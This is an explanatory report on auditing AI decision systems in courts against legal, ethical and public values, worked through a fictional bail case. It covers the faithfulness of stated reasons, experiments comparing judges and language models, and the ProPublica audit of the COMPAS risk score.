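# Auditing AI Decisions in Courts and Other High-Stakes Fields for Agreement with Human Values

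## What auditing an AI decision for its values means

Courts, welfare offices, insurers and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to recommend or draft decisions about people. One proposal for keeping these systems acceptable is to have human auditors systematically examine whether the decisions, and the reasoning behind them, agree with accepted values. Those values may come from law, fundamental rights, professional ethics or public moral opinion.

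Bail decisions show what an audit involves. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Suppose a court uses an AI system to advise on that decision, and two people are charged with theft. The system recommends detaining Ames, listing as reasons that he missed a court date two years ago and has no fixed address. It recommends releasing Burke, who has a steady job and has never missed a hearing. Both sets of reasons sound plausible, and a busy judge might sign both orders. But neither file shows whether the missed court date led to the recommendation about Ames, or how the system treats the thousands of other defendants like him.

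### The kinds of AI in use

Ames and Burke are fictional, but courts already use most of the parts needed to build such a system. The most familiar is the risk score, a statistical estimate of how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date. Developers fit a formula to the records of past defendants and apply it to new ones. The best-known example is COMPAS, which courts in many US states use. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* (Winter, 2022) describes a later risk score, which the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues built from the records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. It uses the defendant's prior record, the current charge and other facts that the judge would also have. Somebody still has to choose how high a score leads to detention.

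Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large bodies of text and can answer questions, draft judgments and write out reasons. Judges use them mainly for research. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey emailed to a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025, of whom 112 replied. More than 60% of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* (Wu) reports that Xavier Rodriguez, a Texas federal judge who co-wrote the survey, has an AI tool turn the court filings into a timeline before a hearing. In areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has it draft the ruling, but only after he has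 decided the case.

Other tools can propose an outcome before the judge has reached one. In February 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court gave half a dozen civil judges access to Learned Hand, which condenses hundreds of pages of motions and can draft a tentative ruling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026). The product combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The court's contract, worth roughly $314,000, includes a plan to test it in criminal, family and probate divisions, according to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026). The company told CalMatters that it tests for bias and accuracy, but by May 2026 it had published no results. The imagined bail system also proposes outcomes, but a person's liberty depends on it from the first day.

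### What counts as an audit

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as a "systematic, independent, and evidence-based evaluation", typically against standards fixed beforehand. From here on, a system audit means a structured examination of an AI system against a stated standard, in which auditors examine many cases or the system itself. The auditors may belong to the organisation that builds or runs the system (an internal audit) or come from outside it (an external audit). Internal audits have the weaker reputation, partly because organisations rarely share the results, according to Verma and colleagues.

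The technique is older than AI. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, traces it to studies of discrimination in which two testers who are alike in nearly everything except, say, ethnicity approach the same landlord. Researchers repeat this with many pairs and look for a pattern in how landlords treat them. In 2014 Sandvig and colleagues proposed testing algorithms in a similar way. An audit of the bail system could use a counterfactual test, which needs no human testers. The auditor would submit Ames's file, change one feature of it, such as his ethnicity, and submit it again to see whether the recommendation changes.

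A full audit involves more than running tests. Kun reports that Ojewale and colleagues interviewed experts, reviewed 435 audit-related tools and divided the work into seven stages. For bail, the stages would run roughly as follows. The auditors establish that the court uses an AI system and what harm it could do, then settle the principles by which to judge it. They gather evidence through whatever access the developer provides, or record the system's behaviour from outside if there is none. They then analyse the results, report them in terms a broad audience can follow, and press for change.

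People easily confuse this kind of audit with several other checks that courts use. One is case-by-case review, in which a person checks each AI output before or after it takes effect. The Los Angeles judges do this because their court requires them to review and edit every draft before adopting it. The European Union's AI Act also requires competent human overseers for high-risk systems, and *Judges-in-the-loop?* (2026) considers what follows when courts give judges that job. A judge who reviews the recommendation on Ames may notice that the system has his address wrong. But she can't tell from any single file that the system recommends detention for homeless defendants far more often than their court attendance would warrant.

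An appeal happens only if somebody objects. Ames can ask a higher court to overturn his detention, and if he wins he goes home, but the AI system will give the same advice about the next defendant like him unless someone changes the system. Defendants who lack the money or knowledge to appeal don't appear in the higher court's records, so a low rate of successful appeals is poor evidence that the advice is sound.

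Accuracy testing compares predictions with what happened, for example by counting how many of the people the system rated likely to miss court did miss it. Accuracy may well be one of the values an auditor checks, but it can't be the only one, because a system could predict well by relying on a factor the law forbids, such as religion.

Certification, finally, is a formal finding that a product meets a set of requirements. Under the AI Act, organisations known as notified bodies, which member states designate, make such findings for some high-risk systems after examining the technical documentation and the way the developers worked. An audit can supply the evidence for a certificate, but how much the certificate is worth depends on which requirements the certifier applied. New York's courts are candid about this. Their technology division approves AI tools, and *From Process to Evidence*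 (2026) explains that approval means a product is technologically safe to use, without implying that it suits any particular task. A New York judge could therefore have an approved tool on her screen that nobody has ever audited for advice on bail. (The same courts' ethics guidance lets a judge delegate drafting to AI, but not judgment.)

### Outcomes, stated reasons and internal workings

An auditor can examine a system's outcomes, its stated reasons or its internal workings, and a good result on one doesn't imply a good result on the others.

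Outcomes are the recommendations themselves. The auditor collects several thousand of them and compares how often the system recommended detention for different groups, or runs counterfactual tests. Neither method requires understanding how the system works, and both fit the way lawyers think about discrimination. Winter explains that direct discrimination depends on the counterfactual question of whether a person would have fared better had they been of a different sex, race or age. Indirect discrimination happens when an apparently neutral criterion, such as a postcode or a credit rating, puts a protected group at a disadvantage, so an auditor has to compare groups to find it.

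Stated reasons are the explanation that a system gives for its decision, including any reasoning it writes before answering. The auditor checks whether they are proper grounds for the decision, as an appeal judge would. A missed court date is a proper ground for worrying that Ames won't turn up, but the reputation of his neighbourhood is not. Stated reasons can expose a fault in a single case that would take thousands of outcomes to detect. Their usefulness depends on what researchers call faithfulness, the degree to which the stated reasons are the factors that produced the decision. If Ames's name influenced the decision but the system cited a missed hearing, an auditor who reads that explanation won't learn that the name played a part.

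A system's internal workings are its formula, its code, the data it learned from and, in a language model, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. With a simple points-based score, an auditor can read off which facts count and by how much if the owner allows it, but Winter notes that the COMPAS formula is a trade secret. An auditor with full access to a language model still can't simply read this off, because the numbers aren't labelled to show which stand for a missed court date and which for a postcode.

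These differences explain why Verma and colleagues distinguish auditability from transparency and explainability. They use transparency to mean that information about a system is available, and explainability to mean the effort to make its processes understandable to people. Auditability means that a system can be independently evaluated against a standard, even if it isn't inherently transparent or explainable. For example, outsiders can audit a bail system's outcomes if its owner lets them submit ten thousand test files, even if nobody outside the company knows how the system works.

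### Specification and assurance

Much of the debate about AI in courts concerns particular values, especially fairness and non-discrimination. *Value Alignment for Advanced Artificial Judicial Intelligence* (Winter, Hollman and Manheim, 2023) addresses the more general problem of aligning an AI judge with goals and values of any kind, so that a legal system can rely on it. Winter's 2022 chapter defines advanced artificial judicial intelligence as an AI system that matches or surpasses human decision-making in every domain relevant to judging, though not necessarily in others.

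That chapter also explains the appeal of AI judges and Winter's concerns about them. He compares AI with human judges rather than with perfection, and he thinks human judges decide bail badly. On more than 100,000 new cases, Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm predicted missed court dates and re-arrests significantly better than the judges had. But Winter worries that, in the longer run, a judiciary without humans might lose its democratic legitimacy. Legislators might then leave it less and less discretion, and judicial independence would shrink with each step. He argues that society should not take that risk until it has the necessary safety mechanisms.

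The 2023 article draws two neglected considerations, specification and assurance, from research on AI safety. Specification means saying what the system should value, and assurance means checking that it does. The field already used both terms. In 2018 Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini sorted the technical problems of AI safety into specification, assurance and robustness (roughly, whether a system keeps working safely in unfamiliar or hostile conditions), in a post introduced by the *new deepmind ai safety research blog* announcement. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the same grouping. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides alignment into specifying how AI systems should act and ensuring that they comply.

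For bail, specification is harder than it sounds. Winter reports that in simulations the algorithm of Kleinberg and colleagues could cut missed court dates and re-arrests by up to 24.7% with as many people jailed as before, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The data don't settle which of these a court should prefer, or what mixture of the two. Somebody has to decide how much jail time for people like Ames is worth one avoided offence, and an instruction to "follow the law" will often leave that open.

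Developers make choices about values even when they don't write them down. *Alignment Plausibility* (2026), a paper on health care, points out that training rewards some responses and discourages others, based on signals that only stand in for what the developers want. The same reasoning applies to courts. A bail system that learns from arrest records, for instance, treats arrest as a stand-in for crime. Writing the values down narrows the gap between the signals and what the developers want, and gives people something to dispute. A clinician can object to a rule that puts a patient's immediate reassurance ahead of long-term wellbeing, but only if the rule is written down.

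Assurance includes everything that gives people grounds for confidence that a system meets its specification, from tests before launch to monitoring afterwards. Audits are one part of it. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) argue that few existing resources for evaluating AI cover both the process of building and deploying a system and the outcomes it produces, and they offer outside assessors a framework that covers both. Assurance also depends on what the specification includes. Suppose an auditor finds that the lack of a fixed address nearly always tips the bail system towards detention. If the specification never mentions housing, the auditor has learned something about the system but cannot report a breach.

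### The argument for auditing

Winter and colleagues outline research directions and suggest that courts adopt specification and assurance mechanisms as their use of AI progresses. The rest of this report is about a bolder claim, that human auditing can keep AI decisions in line with accepted values. Stated as an argument, this claim needs six premises.

1. There is a standard to audit against. People can agree on what a bail recommendation should respect, and can state it precisely enough for an auditor to apply.
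2. Auditors can measure outcomes against that standard. Given enough recommendations, they can tell whether the system treats defendants as the standard requires.
3. The stated reasons are the real ones. When the system cites a missed court date, the missed court date is what moved it towards detention.
4. Behaviour under audit predicts behaviour in use. The system will handle next year's defendants as it handled the auditor's test files.
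5. Human reviewers notice wrong decisions. If the system is wrong about Ames, the judge who reads its recommendation will see that and overrule it.
6. Auditors get access, and someone acts on what they find. The court or the developer lets them in, and a bad report leads to a repair, a penalty or withdrawal of the system.

If all six hold, a court that audits its bail system and keeps a judge reviewing each case has good reason to believe that the system's advice matches accepted values.

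The argument doesn't depend equally on every premise. An auditor who looks only at outcomes can do without the third, but will never learn why the system advised what it did. One who samples live decisions every month relies less on the fourth than one who tests only once, before launch. The fifth concerns case-by-case review, not the audit itself, but the argument needs it because an audit reports on patterns. A system with an excellent overall record will still be wrong about some people, and only a reviewer or an appeal court can correct those decisions. The sixth has two parts, and the second is easy to forget. Kun describes accountability as the power of a forum to demand information, discuss it and impose a sanction, and he is blunt about the sanction: "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." Even if an auditor proves that the system is wrong about people like Ames,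 Ames will stay in jail unless somebody acts on the report.

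## Which values an audit can check against

The first premise of the argument for auditing is that there is a standard to audit against. For the bail system, an auditor could take this standard from the law in force, fundamental rights, the professional ethics of judges or the moral opinions of the public. Often the choice makes no difference: in most countries, jailing Ames for his religion would be wrong under any of them. But these standards conflict on the more ordinary facts that bail courts deal with every day.

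### One recommendation, four standards

Suppose Ames's file also contains a doctor's letter confirming that he missed his court date two years ago because he was in hospital. The system still recommends detaining him for the same two reasons as before, the missed date and the lack of a fixed address.

Positive law is the body of statutes and court decisions in force in a particular place, good or bad. The US federal Bail Reform Act requires judges to consider, among other factors, a defendant's community ties and record of appearing in court. An auditor using a statute like this would find both of the system's reasons on the list. The statute doesn't assign weights to the factors, so she would struggle to show that the system made too much of the missed date, and the recommendation would probably pass.

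Fundamental rights constrain ordinary statutes, so a recommendation can comply with the local bail law and still violate a fundamental right. The European Convention on Human Rights protects liberty, and an auditor who checks against that right will ask whether Ames needed to go to jail. Text-message reminders or weekly visits to a police station might have been enough to get him to court. A system that only ever recommends jail or unconditional release fails this check because it leaves out those options in every case.

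Professional ethics covers how a judge reaches a decision as well as what she decides. *Heart Versus Head* (2015), an article in the Texas Law Review, notes that judicial oaths require judges to put their feelings towards litigants aside. By this standard, the system's lack of pity for Ames is not a fault. But codes of judicial conduct also generally require a judge to hear each side. If the auditor removes the doctor's letter from the file and the recommendation does not change, she may accept the result and still object that the system took no account of his explanation.

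Public moral opinion seems the most democratic standard, but it is hard to determine because people's answers depend on the question. According to *Heart Versus Head*, politicians and the public expect and even demand that judges be dispassionate. People surveyed on whether judges should treat all missed court dates alike might well say yes. If the same people saw the doctor's letter, many would probably send Ames home. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, gave laypeople and legal professionals cases in which following the rule conflicted with doing justice in the particular case, and found that people balanced the two.

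Four auditors could therefore read the same file, and one could pass the system, another fail it, a third object to the procedure and a fourth ask for a better survey. If an auditor reports only that the system "agrees with accepted values", the court can't tell which values the auditor checked it against.

### How judges and models decided the same cases

An auditor who chooses professional ethics as the standard still has to decide whether to check the AI against what judges profess or what they do. Experiments with US federal judges suggest that the two can differ considerably.

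In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 judges 55 minutes each to decide an appeal based on a real one at the international tribunal that tried war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The briefs addressed a single, easily understood point of law, but the file came in four versions. The defendant appeared either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and a weak precedent (an earlier decision with some bearing on the case) either supported the lower court's ruling or went against it.

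The precedent had no detectable effect, though law professors surveyed by the researchers had expected it to matter more than the defendant's character. The rates at which judges upheld the ruling differed by 45 percent between the two defendants, although the defendant's character had no legal bearing on the appeal. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but didn't mention the defendant's characteristics. With only about eight judges for each version, the true size of the effect is uncertain.

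*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 judges with 91 students at elite US law schools on this kind of case. Sympathy was strongly associated with the judges' decisions and the law wasn't, while the reverse was true for the students.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, then gave the appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model released in 2024. As with the students, precedent strongly affected its rulings and sympathy did not. Posner and Saran tried to make it behave more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it outright to consider sympathy. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the chatbot Claude drafted and Posner and Saran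 lightly edited.

Posner and Saran call the model a formalist. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) gives a simple example of formalism. A statute allows 15 days to file an appeal, with no exceptions. A party files on day 16 because the lawyer was in hospital. A formalist judge dismisses the appeal, while a non-formalist judge accepts it, citing the purpose of the deadline and the unfairness of enforcing it here.

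A second experiment with judges had a different result. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied to an ordinary car accident case. Older doctrine has a fixed rule, the law of the place where the accident happened, while modern doctrine has a looser standard that requires judges to weigh which state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The experiment varied the state where the court sat (Wyoming or South Dakota), the states where the accident happened and where the parties lived (Kansas or Nebraska), and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

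This time sympathy had no effect, and the law had at best a weak one. In an earlier version of the paper, Klerman and Spamann reported that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages. In a later post on the study, Spamann and Klerman (2023) added that judges who should have applied the modern standard tended to follow the old rule instead, and that there was some bias towards plaintiffs in general.

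In an April 2026 lecture, which the University of Chicago Law School reported in *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that AI models given the choice-of-law problem applied the governing law with complete consistency and made no mistakes. So the models followed the law more closely than the judges did in both experiments, but sympathy drew the judges away from it only in the war-crimes appeal.

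Each of these two experiments used a single case, which is too little evidence for a general theory of how models judge. Katz and Zamir's study is broader, with six experiments that used short written cases and collected about 50,000 decisions from laypeople, legal professionals (including judges) and three models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasoning when told to follow the law, and they disregarded the rules when told to decide by what was just. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less formalistic, but they remained far more rigid than people.

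One sentence of instructions can therefore change which values a model applies. An auditor who tests the bail system needs the court's exact instructions and has to test again if someone rewrites them. The role a model is given also matters. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models played jurors with varied backgrounds in controversial criminal cases. The simulated jurors held on to early impressions, and their ideology or their affinity with the defendant drove some of their decisions, so the formalism GPT-4o showed on appeal isn't a fixed property of language models.

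### Whether following the rule counts as a pass

An auditor could repeat the war-crimes experiment on the bail system by submitting the same file twice, once with a likeable defendant and once with an unpleasant one. If the recommendation doesn't change, she has to decide whether to record that as agreement with accepted values or a departure from them.

There is a good case for calling the model aligned. The judges swore to set their feelings aside, and the model did what they had sworn to do. Sympathy also tends to reward people who present well, and a defendant who loses out because a judge disliked him has little basis for an appeal, since the dislike won't appear in the written reasons. If a rule is too harsh, the legislature can soften it for everyone, whereas a judge who quietly makes an exception helps only the people she sympathizes with.

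Posner leans the other way. In his lecture, he pointed out that students share the model's formalism and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" If experience turns a rule-following student into a judge who sometimes departs from the rule, those departures may be part of what experience teaches. Claude makes this argument in the summary it drafted, and adds that AI could be valuable where strict application of rules is desirable. Posner and Saran inserted a remark there that they doubt there are many such cases. Counting departures as errors is also a problem because, when the law is a loose standard, a judge who reaches an unexpected result may be using the discretion it gives her.

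I think much of the disagreement dissolves once it is clear which facts the law treats as relevant.

The defendant's character was irrelevant to the war-crimes appeal, which concerned a point of law. In a bail decision, though, the judge must assess a particular person, and why Ames missed his hearing bears directly on whether he will miss the next one. Even under a fairly strict reading of the law, a system may ignore how likeable he is, but it fails the audit if it ignores the doctor's letter. Before testing, the auditor needs to list which facts should change the recommendation and which shouldn't.

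Some facts will fit on neither list. Suppose Ames is looking after a sick parent. This is weak evidence about whether he will come to court, but many people would want a judge to consider it. Posner and Saran conclude that whether the model was a better or a worse judge may depend less on progress in AI than on questions about the nature of law that scholars have argued over for centuries. If so, a more capable model won't settle how a judge should treat the parent's illness.

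One way around the problem is to average what judges do. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compares GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges who chose sentences in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. The researchers measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence. An average smooths out individual quirks but keeps any bias that most of the judges share. If nearly all of them are too hard on homeless defendants, a system that matches the average will be too hard on Ames, and the audit will rate it as fully accurate.

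### Codified and equitable justice

The legal scholars Re and Solow-Niederman call the two ideals behind this dispute equitable justice and codified justice. Under equitable justice, a judge considers the whole situation and uses discretionary moral judgment to do what is right. Codified justice favours standardisation over discretion and treats uniform decisions as a good. A court devoted to it would give the same answer to every defendant with one missed hearing and no address.

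Re and Solow-Niederman predict that AI will change which kind of justice people want. AI offers efficiency and at least the appearance of impartiality, which are the attractions of codified justice. As courts adopt AI, lawyers and the public will come to care more about consistency, which will make AI look like a better judge. Re and Solow-Niederman expect the greatest impact in areas such as criminal justice and appeals, where people often consider discretionary moral judgment most important. They also worry that AI will make the legal system harder to understand and leave people alienated from it and disillusioned.

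If they are right, an auditor who relies on public opinion or professional ethics is using a standard that changes over time. Suppose that when the court installs the bail system, 70% of local residents think a judge should excuse Ames's missed hearing. Ten years later, only 40% do. The system has not changed and still recommends detention, but it now passes the audit it failed at the start.

A court could write its standard down before it installs the system, so that anyone who later wants to change it has to argue for the change openly. The old values wouldn't necessarily be better, since residents may have changed their minds for good reasons, such as seeing how unevenly judges used their discretion. Another possible response is to divide the work between human and AI judges, but Re and Solow-Niederman think this brings its own difficulties. They think the most promising response is for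 government to take a larger part in shaping the market for AI justice.

### The case for using law

Law has an advantage over opinion here, because legislatures and courts change it in public and leave a record. Kolt and colleagues base their case for what they call legal alignment on this kind of legitimacy. Developers currently train most AI systems to follow the developers' own policies, often written with little public input, whereas laws in a democracy ideally come from transparent processes that a political community recognises as legitimate. One of Kolt and colleagues' proposals is to design AI systems to obey the rules that would bind a human in the same position, whether or not those rules legally apply to machines.

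For bail, using the law as the standard would let the auditor borrow an existing standard and spare her from deciding what is right, which nobody elected her to do. But "follow the law" leaves several choices open. Kolt and colleagues list some of them: which jurisdiction's law applies, which areas of law count, how to interpret the rules, and how much assurance of compliance to demand. The jurisdiction is obvious for a county court, but a company selling one bail system to courts in twenty states may need twenty standards. Interpretation is harder because the options include following a statute's literal words and reading it in light of its purpose, as in the dispute over the appeal filed on day 16.

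Written rules also don't cover every case. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart argued that regulating the future is so difficult because lawmakers don't know what facts will arise and haven't fully settled what they are aiming at. Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, answers that courts have long managed both problems through precedent. A judge with a new case starts from the statutes and looks for a pattern in earlier decisions. If more than one pattern fits, she chooses between them by considering justice, policy or principle. She then gives her reasons, and later judges draw on her decision, so each case makes the law a little more specific.

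Caputo sees the same structure in AI. A language model learns patterns from past text and extends them to new situations, and alignment researchers try to steer it when several answers would fit. One way to steer it is Constitutional AI, which trains a model against a written list of principles. Caputo compares this to Ronald Dworkin's view that judges should interpret the law in light of its underlying principles. Some researchers are instead building collections of decided cases for models to consult, which he compares to Cass Sunstein's account of legal reasoning as analogy from case to case.

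With this approach, nobody would have to write a perfect rule about missed hearings in bail cases. The court could decide a few dozen cases carefully, with reasons: one defendant was in hospital, another was in custody elsewhere, a third never received the letter, and a fourth forgot. The auditor would then check whether the system treats new cases like the decided cases they most resemble. Precedent partly answers Re and Solow-Niederman, because a standard made of cases can be consistent and still allow exceptions.

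The method depends on judges recording what influenced their decisions. In the war-crimes experiment, the judges' written reasons focused on a precedent that had no detectable effect on the outcome and left out sympathy, which had a large effect. Posner similarly says that AI learns from the "official story" of law in published opinions. An auditor who bases her standard on such opinions checks the system against what judges say they do. That may be a better standard than what they actually do, but it doesn't describe how courts have treated people.

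A language model cannot supply the missing objectivity either. Some judges and scholars have suggested using models to find the ordinary meaning of a statute's words, so that less depends on the judge. Pruss and Allen argue that using models this way only highlights the discretionary decisions involved in inferring ordinary meaning.

A system that always obeys the law can still have its own values where the law allows a choice. For *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Vanderbilt Law School researchers asked five AI systems whether someone should break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other party can be fully compensated. Across 158,388 answers, the systems' baseline rates of recommending breach spanned roughly 96 percentage points. GPT-5 recommended it every time when the person asking wasn't a lawyer, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Courts generally permit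 a party to break a contract and pay damages, so an auditor checking only for legality could pass both systems.

Kolt and colleagues accept that law isn't enough, and describe legal alignment as a "lower bound". The first premise is well supported for that lower bound, because an auditor can state precisely that ethnicity must not affect a bail recommendation, or that the system must consider release on conditions. Fairness of outcomes across groups is harder to specify because there are several ways to measure it. The premise weakens as the standard requires more judgment. To check whether the system weighed Ames's circumstances wisely, the auditor needs someone who can tell good reasoning from bad.

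### Who can grade the reasons

Lawyers are the natural graders of legal reasons. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) had lawyers do this grading for cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The researchers trained a small language model for legal text to predict from the case documents whether the court would find a violation. It did reasonably well, with an F1 score of 0.77 (missed violations and false alarms both lower the score, and 1 is perfect). They then used two techniques to pick out the passages, called rationales, on which the model's prediction seemed to depend.

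One legal expert read the facts of ten cases and marked the passages they considered support for finding a violation. A second expert saw only the passages selected by the first expert and by each of the two techniques, and judged whether each set supported a violation and whether it was enough to conclude that one had occurred. Nine of the ten sets from one technique failed both tests, as did seven of the ten from the other.

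Much of the material was barely intelligible, including stray dates, nouns without verbs and fragments such as "stated that, based". The human expert had chosen whole paragraphs or long unbroken passages that told the story in order. Yet the better technique had scored well on automatic measures of faithfulness, including 0.61 on one measure, compared with 0.25 for passages chosen at random. The model could often predict the court's decision from text that a lawyer would not accept as a reason.

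Current language models write fluent explanations, so an auditor is unlikely to meet that problem in a 2026 bail system. How much experts agree with one another matters more. Four legal experts developed the grading guidelines by working through twelve pilot decisions and discussing their disagreements. In a training round on five cases, the experts judged separately whether each extracted passage supported the outcome. Namazov and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.73 for one technique and 0.53 for the other. By convention, 0.8 is good and anything below about 0.67 is too low to rely on.

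Those figures need careful interpretation because the experts, by majority vote, rejected 146 of 159 passages from one technique and 162 of 170 from the other. When nearly every answer is "no", graders can agree most of the time and still get a low alpha, because chance alone would produce a lot of agreement. The disagreements were probably mostly about the few passages that at least one expert thought had merit, which are the ones an auditor would care about. The team later dropped this passage-by-passage grading because single passages revealed so little, so the main results rest on one expert's view of complete sets.

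Using AI to do the grading would make it cheaper. Namazov and colleagues asked three open models, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Gemma 2, to answer the second expert's questions, and measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, a similar scale for two graders. When given no examples, Llama scored highest on whether the passages were sufficient, at 0.40, but with only 30 sets of passages the plausible range ran from 0.05 to 0.71. Gemma scored −0.03, no better than chance. On whether the passages supported a violation, the scores ran from −0.23 to 0.29. All three models are now old, and stronger ones may do better, but someone would first have to check their answers against lawyers' answers.

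Even the official answers can be wrong. The team examined an earlier, widely used collection of cases from the same court and found that the court had actually ruled "no violation" in only 652 of the 3,549 training cases with that label. Most of the rest were applications that the court had rejected as inadmissible without deciding whether a violation had occurred. An auditor who relied on those labels would have marked a system down for disagreeing with decisions that the court never made.

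### Tests of moral reasoning

Researchers who study moral reasoning more generally also face the problem that the right verdict doesn't guarantee a good reason. Many tests present a model with a moral scenario and check whether it picks the expected action. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) argues that nobody can claim a model can reason morally without evaluating its reasoning. *MoReBench* (2025) also evaluates "procedural and pluralistic" moral reasoning, as its subtitle indicates, and not only outcomes.

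A rubric is the usual tool for this kind of grading. The graders agree beforehand what a good answer should contain and award marks for each item. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, divide moral competence into five parts that would suit a bail rubric. The system should pick out the morally relevant facts in Ames's file, such as the hospital stay. It should give each fact a sensible weight, say why it matters, and combine the facts into a coherent judgment. It should also recognise when information is missing. If the file didn't explain the missed hearing, the best response might be to ask about it before recommending anything.

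Kilov and colleagues also criticise earlier tests for highlighting the morally important features in advance. Real bail files have no such highlighting, and an important doctor's letter may be on page 40 among unrelated papers.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a roadmap for evaluating moral competence, published by researchers led by Julia Haas at Google DeepMind. One obstacle they identify is the facsimile problem, in which a tester may be unable to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. A model trained on thousands of discussions of bail can write a humane paragraph about hospital stays without taking them into account in the next case it handles. Another obstacle is that moral competence depends on many interacting considerations, including some that are not moral and some that are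 irrelevant. A tester therefore has to run many counterfactual tests, changing facts that ought to matter as well as facts that ought not to.

With a good rubric, an auditor could check whether the bail system identified the doctor's letter, explained why it mattered and asked for missing information. The rubric would be less help in deciding how much weight each fact should get. Two graders could agree on every item, including full marks for mentioning Ames's hospital stay and his lack of an address, and still disagree about whether he should spend the night in jail.

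## Checking whether outcomes are fair

Outcomes should be easier to audit than reasons, because an auditor can count them and compare them with what the defendants did afterwards. The second premise of the argument for auditing is that such measurements can show whether the system meets the standard. In 2016 journalists measured the COMPAS risk score this way and concluded that it was biased against black defendants. The developer rejected that conclusion, although its own figures didn't contradict the journalists' figures.

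### The audit of COMPAS

COMPAS rates a defendant from 1 (lowest risk) to 10, using a questionnaire and official records. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, obtained the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, then searched court and jail records for new arrests. It published its data and described its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

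ProPublica counted any new arrest within two years as reoffending, apart from traffic tickets, some minor local violations and arrests for missing a hearing. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated a medium or high score as a flag. Its final sample had 7,214 people, including 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
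|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of flags that were right | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom COMPAS had flagged. COMPAS had flagged 805 of the 1,795 black defendants who had no new arrest. The rate for white defendants was about half as high. The opposite mistake, giving a low score to someone who went on to reoffend, was much more common for white defendants. After adjusting for prior offences, age, sex and later arrests, ProPublica still found black defendants 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

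Northpointe replied that this was the wrong comparison. A judge setting bail knows whether the score has flagged a defendant but not whether that defendant will reoffend, so a flag needs to indicate the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. COMPAS did well by that test, since 63% of flagged black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants had a new arrest. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls this property predictive parity and confirms that COMPAS roughly had it. In the summer of 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Loomis* that judges could continue to consider COMPAS scores.

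Both sides had missed a mistake in the data, which Barenstein (2019) identified in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. A researcher has to follow someone for two years to know that they had no new arrest in that time. ProPublica's records ended around 1 April 2016, so the sample should have excluded everyone whom the county scored after 1 April 2014. ProPublica had removed these people only if they had no new arrest, which left 998 extra reoffenders in the sample.

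Correcting the mistake lowers the rearrest rate from 51% to 43% for black defendants and from 39% to 30% for white defendants. The share of flags that were right drops to 55% for black defendants and 49% for white defendants. The false positive rates don't change, because they depend only on people without a new arrest, and ProPublica had selected those correctly. So ProPublica's main finding still holds, but COMPAS's flags were right only about half the time. Barenstein could work this out because the journalists had published their data, and if the data had been confidential, the error might never have been corrected.

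### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that the disagreement would have arisen with almost any risk score. One equation links the quantities that the two sides were arguing about:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the score flags.
- p is the share of the group that reoffends, often called the base rate.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
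- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag.

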